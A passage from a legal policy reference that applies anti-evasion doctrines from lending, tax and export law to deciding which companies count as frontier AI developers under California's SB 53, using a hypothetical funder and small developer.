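To make its 50% threshold harder to evade, BIS kept its power to list companies below it and told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that calls for further checks. A therefore gains less by selling a single percentage point, but an exporter dealing with C would again have to judge for itself how much checking was enough.

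## Applying the anti-evasion doctrines to AI developers

In the S and L example, a company with $40 billion in revenue pays for a frontier model and sells it, yet nobody owes California's fullest duties because a small company did the training. Lending, tax and export law have several doctrines for such deals, and they lead to different results. Some authors have proposed AI rules that resemble these doctrines, and a vetoed California bill contained two such rules. The true-developer test drafted below and the applications to S and L are original to this reference.

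### A true-developer test

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it trained the model or initiated the training. A true-developer test would add companies that play the main part in some other way. The clause might provide that a person is also a frontier developer if it has the leading position on at least three of these factors, including factor 2 or factor 5:

1. paying for the training, whether through fees, shares, loans or computing bills
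2. deciding on the model's design and release
3. receiving the revenue from the model
4. bearing liability for harm the model causes, including through promises to cover another company's losses
5. being able to change, restrict or withdraw the model

A court would look at each company's contracts and at what the company could do in practice. Requiring factor 2 or 5 protects a bank that lends money to S or a fund that owns shares in S, since neither decides anything about the model.

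The clause also allows a model to have more than one developer. A judge in a true-lender case has to choose between the bank and the nonbank, because the choice determines which state's interest limit applies. Publishing a safety framework doesn't require that choice, so S and L can both be developers. That would avoid part of the "muddle" that Levitin describes in the lending cases.

The table applies the test to the original deal and two variants. It assumes that S designed the model, that L runs it on its own computers, and that each company is liable for its own conduct.

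| | Original deal | L fine-tunes the finished model | L gains a majority of S's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for training | L | L | L |
| Design and release | Split, since S designed the model and L decides who gets it | L | L, because it can overrule S |
| Revenue | L | L | L |
| Liability | Split | Split | Split |
| Change or withdrawal | L | L | L |
| Who owes the fullest duties under the true-developer test | L | L | L, and S through the affiliate rule |
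| Who owes them under the affiliate rule alone | Nobody | Nobody | S |

L only just meets the test in the original deal. If S ran the model on rented servers and could cut off L's access, S would lead on factor 5, and L would lead on only two factors. L might agree to this but keep paying S's server bills so that it could still stop the service. A court would then have to decide whether S's control was real, much as judges have had to do with FinWise's veto over OppFi's lending criteria. With fine-tuning, L has less room to restructure, because it would still lead on funding, design and revenue after moving the model to S's servers.

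When L holds a majority of the votes, the affiliate rule is easier to use because the state can prove control from a voting record. But it places duties only on S, so California could fine only S, which has $80 million in revenue.

The true-developer test needs much more evidence, including funding agreements, computing invoices, revenue shares and records of who approved the release. Outsiders see almost none of this, and SB 53 gives the state no specific power to demand such contracts. The act's whistleblower protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but those employees may never see the contract with L. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff, but the state would still depend on one of them coming forward.

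### Adding up affiliates and funders

The affiliate rule is already law, so legislators who wanted to cover L could lower its threshold for affiliation. They could count the revenue of any company that owns 25% of the developer, or use the British standard of material influence. A 25% rule would cover L, which owns 40% of S, but it would also cover a passive fund with the same stake. A 50% ownership rule like the one in export control would miss L.

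Another approach is to look at spending, which several proposals use as a trigger:

- Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.
- Anthropic (2026), in its policy framework, would cover developers of models above 10^25 operations that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
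- ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover a company that has trained a model of at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

S and L could split the conditions in ARI's version between them, because S did the training and L spent the money. Anthropic's recommended scope does not mention affiliates, so even a wholly owned subsidiary could argue that only its own revenue and spending count. Both gaps are easy to close. If the law counted money that others spend on a developer's behalf, S would meet ARI's spending condition whenever its training run cost $100 million or more. The duties would then fall on S, and L would presumably have to pay for the compliance work.

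Users may be harder to reassign than revenue. A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year and summed across affiliates under common control. People who use L's product are using S's model, so they would arguably count towards S's total even if L received all the revenue. But the threshold would not cover a powerful model that L sold only to a few large businesses or kept for itself.

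### Liability for distributors

Maryland did not have to decide who made the loans before it fined CashCall for arranging them. A similar AI law would bar companies from selling access to a frontier model unless somebody had published a safety framework for it. To penalize L for selling access to S's model, the state would need to prove only that the model exceeded the computing threshold, that L sold it, and that no framework existed.

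Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a similar rule for foreign models. FINRA is the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under federal supervision, and Thomas wants one like it for AI developers. Cloud companies, resellers and deployers could not offer a foreign model until the new body had certified that version for American use. A company deploying an open model would also have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas would make domestic developers members of the body, so applying the distributor rule to a domestic deal like S and L's goes beyond the proposal.

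Such a ban could burden small resellers who have no influence over the developer. Legislators could limit it to distributors with revenue above $500 million, which would still include L. The distributor would also have to know how much computing went into the model, and only S could provide that information. The ban would not help if L used the model only inside its own business.

### Duties on cloud hosts

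A bank regulator can end a rent-a-bank programme by acting against the bank. AI developers have no chartered partner, but most need a lot of computing power, and a regulator could similarly restrict them by acting against the company that supplies it.

The vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. An operator would have had to record the customer's identity, purpose and source of payment, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down that customer's computing promptly. The payment record would have shown that L was paying for S's training, which is evidence a true-developer test needs.

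The comparison with banks has limits. A bank that defies its regulator can lose its charter, while a cluster operator that broke SB 1047's rules would have faced a fine of $50,000 for a first violation and no more than $10 million for a series of related ones. S could avoid the checks by dividing its training among several hosts, none of which supplied enough computing to trigger them. If L trained the model in its own data centre, L would be checking itself. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval of frontier models before training and before release, treats better tracking and detection of computing use as an urgent research need.

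### A general anti-evasion clause

SB 1047 also contained an anti-evasion clause. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had structured themselves to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure would have frustrated the state's attempt to recover penalties or damages. A companion provision would have voided contracts in which a developer shifted its liability under the bill to customers in return for access to its products.

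This clause would probably not have applied to L. It covered affiliated companies, and it helped the state collect from a developer that had already broken the law. S breaks no law by not publishing a framework that only large developers must publish. The clause also required proof of purpose, and L has ordinary commercial reasons for funding S.

Thomas suggests a broader power that would let a federal supervisor designate companies one at a time if they were "plainly structured to evade the rules". The supervisor would also control the membership threshold, because established developers would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage. Designation gives a company notice before it owes anything, whereas under the economic substance doctrine in tax, a taxpayer may learn only in an audit that a deal has failed. But the word "plainly" would probably keep the supervisor from designating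 S and L. The power would work best against a shell company that trained nothing and had no employees.

How open-ended an anti-evasion clause should be depends partly on how well regulators understand the activity. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) recommends starting frontier AI regulation mostly with high-level principles, since specific rules can quickly become outdated, and making it more specific over time. The chapter is about safety requirements, so applying its reasoning to coverage is an inference. The case for a broad standard is at least as good for coverage, because frontier training deals are few and varied, and Kaplow favours standards under those conditions.

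### Effects and safe harbours

A law can also apply wherever a model has effects, regardless of where its developer is. The New York Legislature wrote the RAISE Act to cover frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If S trained the model in Norway and L sold it to New Yorkers, the act would apply, and L's customer list would prove it. But this rule determines only which state's law governs the model, so S would still be the developer and would still be too small to owe the fullest duties.

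Effects-based rules are most useful against moves abroad. Yew and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers state explicitly that the AI Act still covers a system when a company puts human reviewers or ordinary software between the AI and the Europeans it affects. Such a rule still fails against a foreign developer with no assets or business partners in the market, and in the United States it can run into the constitutional limits under which Oregon lost one clause of its lending law.

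Colorado's settlement with Avant and Marlette suggests a more cooperative approach. California could promise not to treat a funder like L as a developer if S decided when to release the model and could sell it through other companies, S published a full safety framework, and L gave the state a confidential copy of the funding and revenue terms. L would then know before investing whether California would treat it as a developer.

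Colorado had leverage, however, because it had already sued both lenders. California has no such leverage over L, which has broken no rule. Anthropic argues that complying with a federal AI regime should not in itself give a developer immunity or a safe harbour under state law. A safe harbour that settled only who counts as the developer would be compatible with that position, because L could still be liable for any harm it caused.

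Each approach gives L a different way to restructure the original deal.

| Approach | Effect on L | What the state must prove | L's cheapest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-developer test | Owes the fullest duties | L's lead on three factors | Let S run the model |
| Present affiliate rule | None | L's control of S | Keep its stake below control |
| Spending by others counts | None directly, but S owes the duties | The cost of training | Fund a cheaper run |
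| Distributor liability | Cannot sell without a framework | A sale and a missing framework | Use the model only internally |
| Cloud-host checks | The state can learn that L pays | Nothing about L | Split the training among hosts |
| SB 1047's clause | Probably none | Affiliation, purpose and a frustrated penalty | Record its business reasons |
| Effects-based jurisdiction | None | Use of the model in the state | None needed |
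| Negotiated safe harbour | Owes what it agrees to | A broken promise | Refuse to sign |

Distributor liability looks like the best single answer to this deal because it requires the least evidence and L can escape it only by giving up sales. A true-developer test would also help with models that L keeps for its own use, though L might escape it by moving them to S's servers.

### How AI differs from lending

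A court can compare a loan's 160% interest rate with a 36% cap and calculate what the borrower overpaid. There is no comparable measure of an AI model's danger, so legislators regulate things they can count, such as computing operations and revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that a verification problem makes enforcement at the AI frontier fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

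Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if a law covered models according to how dangerous they are, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties or disclose them. Even the amount of computing is a less precise measure than an interest rate because, as they point out, a law has to settle whether to count failed training runs or the computing that generates artificial training data. A true-developer test avoids some of these problems, because payments and contractual powers leave records. But a court could not order L to refund anyone, since nobody can say how much safer the model would have been with a framework.

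The remedies differ even more. Illinois voids loans above its cap, which gives investors a strong reason to check the law first. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers. Thomas reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, later lifted, to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model on its release. ARI would create a similar emergency power by statute, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

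Neither power helps once a developer has published the weights. *Certified Safe* recounts how the US Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors in 1937 to recover a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. They retrieved the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died. Published weights can't be recovered this way, because anyone who has downloaded them can copy them indefinitely.

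If a lawsuit over the true developer of an open model lasted as long as OppFi's dispute with California, the model would have spread long before the case ended. A rule that applies before release, such as a condition on distribution or an advance designation, therefore suits AI better than a court's later finding about who the developer was.

Judges would also have much less precedent to draw on. Usury law has centuries of decisions, many from suits by borrowers, while SB 53 has no case law. Only the state's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and only whistleblowers can bring private suits under the act. New York's law rules out private suits for violations altogether. With one potential plaintiff for penalties in each state and few frontier developers, an open-ended test might stay vague for many years.

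L also gains less from avoiding the law than OppFi does, because current AI laws mostly require disclosure. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. CSIS found that states passed the AI bills that resembled existing industry practice, while the strictest proposals failed.

Stricter laws would make avoidance more profitable. A federal draft called the Great American AI Act includes penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The draft also adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. S might escape even the basic duties, depending on where Congress set the threshold. Under an approval system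 like the one in *Certified Safe*, a company that avoided coverage could start selling months before its competitors.

### Whether courts could act without new wording

SB 53's word "initiated" and its instruction to construe the act liberally give judges some room to look past the form of a deal. Suppose S were a shell with no engineers, and L's staff trained the model under S's name. A judge could follow *Janisse*, the California case about a dummy lender, and find without a new statute that L had trained the model.

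The real S is not a dummy, because it designed and trained the model. That is a larger contribution than FinWise makes to an OppFi loan, and the judge in *Hewlett* found no evidence that FinWise was a dummy. Under that approach, L would win easily.

A judge who preferred to weigh the whole arrangement would face a different problem, because SB 53 already has a rule for related companies, and that rule depends on control. Treating L as a developer because it paid for the training and took the revenue would add a second rule that the legislature did not write. L could also point out that legislators passed a clause on corporate formalities in SB 1047 and left it out of SB 53 a year later. California could reply that the omitted clause dealt mainly with collecting money from affiliates, so its absence is weak evidence about who counts as a developer. L probably has the stronger argument, because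 a company needs fair warning before the state fines it for not publishing a document.

The end of *Chevron* deference matters little for SB 53, because *Loper Bright* concerned federal agencies. The larger obstacle is that the act gives no California agency the power to write a true-developer test. The only rules it authorises on developers' duties are ones by the Office of Emergency Services recognising equivalent federal standards for reporting incidents. If the attorney general announced a test anyway, L could call it an "underground regulation", as OppFi did with the true-lender doctrine. New York may have more flexibility, because the RAISE Act gives its Department of Financial Services rulemaking authority.

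*Loper Bright* would matter more under a federal AI statute, because judges would not have to defer to an agency that read "developer" to include a funder. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also discusses the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. An agency that extended AI duties to investors on its own initiative would invite a challenge under that doctrine. Congress could prevent that by expressly telling the agency to write anti-evasion rules, as it did for swaps in the Dodd-Frank Act.

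Legislators can change a statute's wording quickly. New York's governor signed the rewritten RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, less than three months after legislators introduced the rewrite, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Whether such tests would deter useful partnerships

S may be unable to train a frontier model without L's money. If funding S could make L count as a frontier developer, L might build its own model instead, and the market would have one fewer independent developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour high spending thresholds partly because burdens on start-ups push the market further towards concentration. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to innovation that benefits society.

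The test could also discourage careful behaviour. L might want the right to stop S from releasing a dangerous model, but that right would count towards factors 2 and 5, so L's lawyers might advise giving it up. Lending has the opposite incentive, because closer supervision by the bank makes the partnership easier to defend. Legislators could reduce the problem by excluding from the test any veto that L may use only for safety reasons, although a court would then have to judge whether L had ever used it for something else.

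Most investors would be unlikely to count as developers under a test with several factors. Suppose L kept its 40% stake and paid for the computing, but S ran the model and sold it through several companies. L would outrank S only on funding, so it would not be a developer. The British competition authority used similar reasoning when it emphasised that Google's agreements with Anthropic were not exclusive.

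Coverage also imposes little burden for now. If the law allowed both companies to use one framework, L's main burden would be making sure that S wrote it. A duty to publish a framework does not restrict L's prices, so it should deter much less activity than *Madden* did in lending. Nobody has measured the effect on AI partnerships.

Uncertainty is harder to dismiss, since L might not learn whether it counted as a developer until a court ruled. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. That is plausible for L but less so for S, which could run out of money while waiting for L's lawyers to study the question. An agency could give binding answers before the companies signed and create a safe harbour for standard terms.

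The reply to the deterrence argument becomes weaker as the duties grow. If L had to pay for yearly audits, or could be liable for harm caused by a model that S designed, funding S would be much riskier. Legislators would then have to weigh the loss of some independent developers against the benefit of making a company with $40 billion in revenue responsible for the model.
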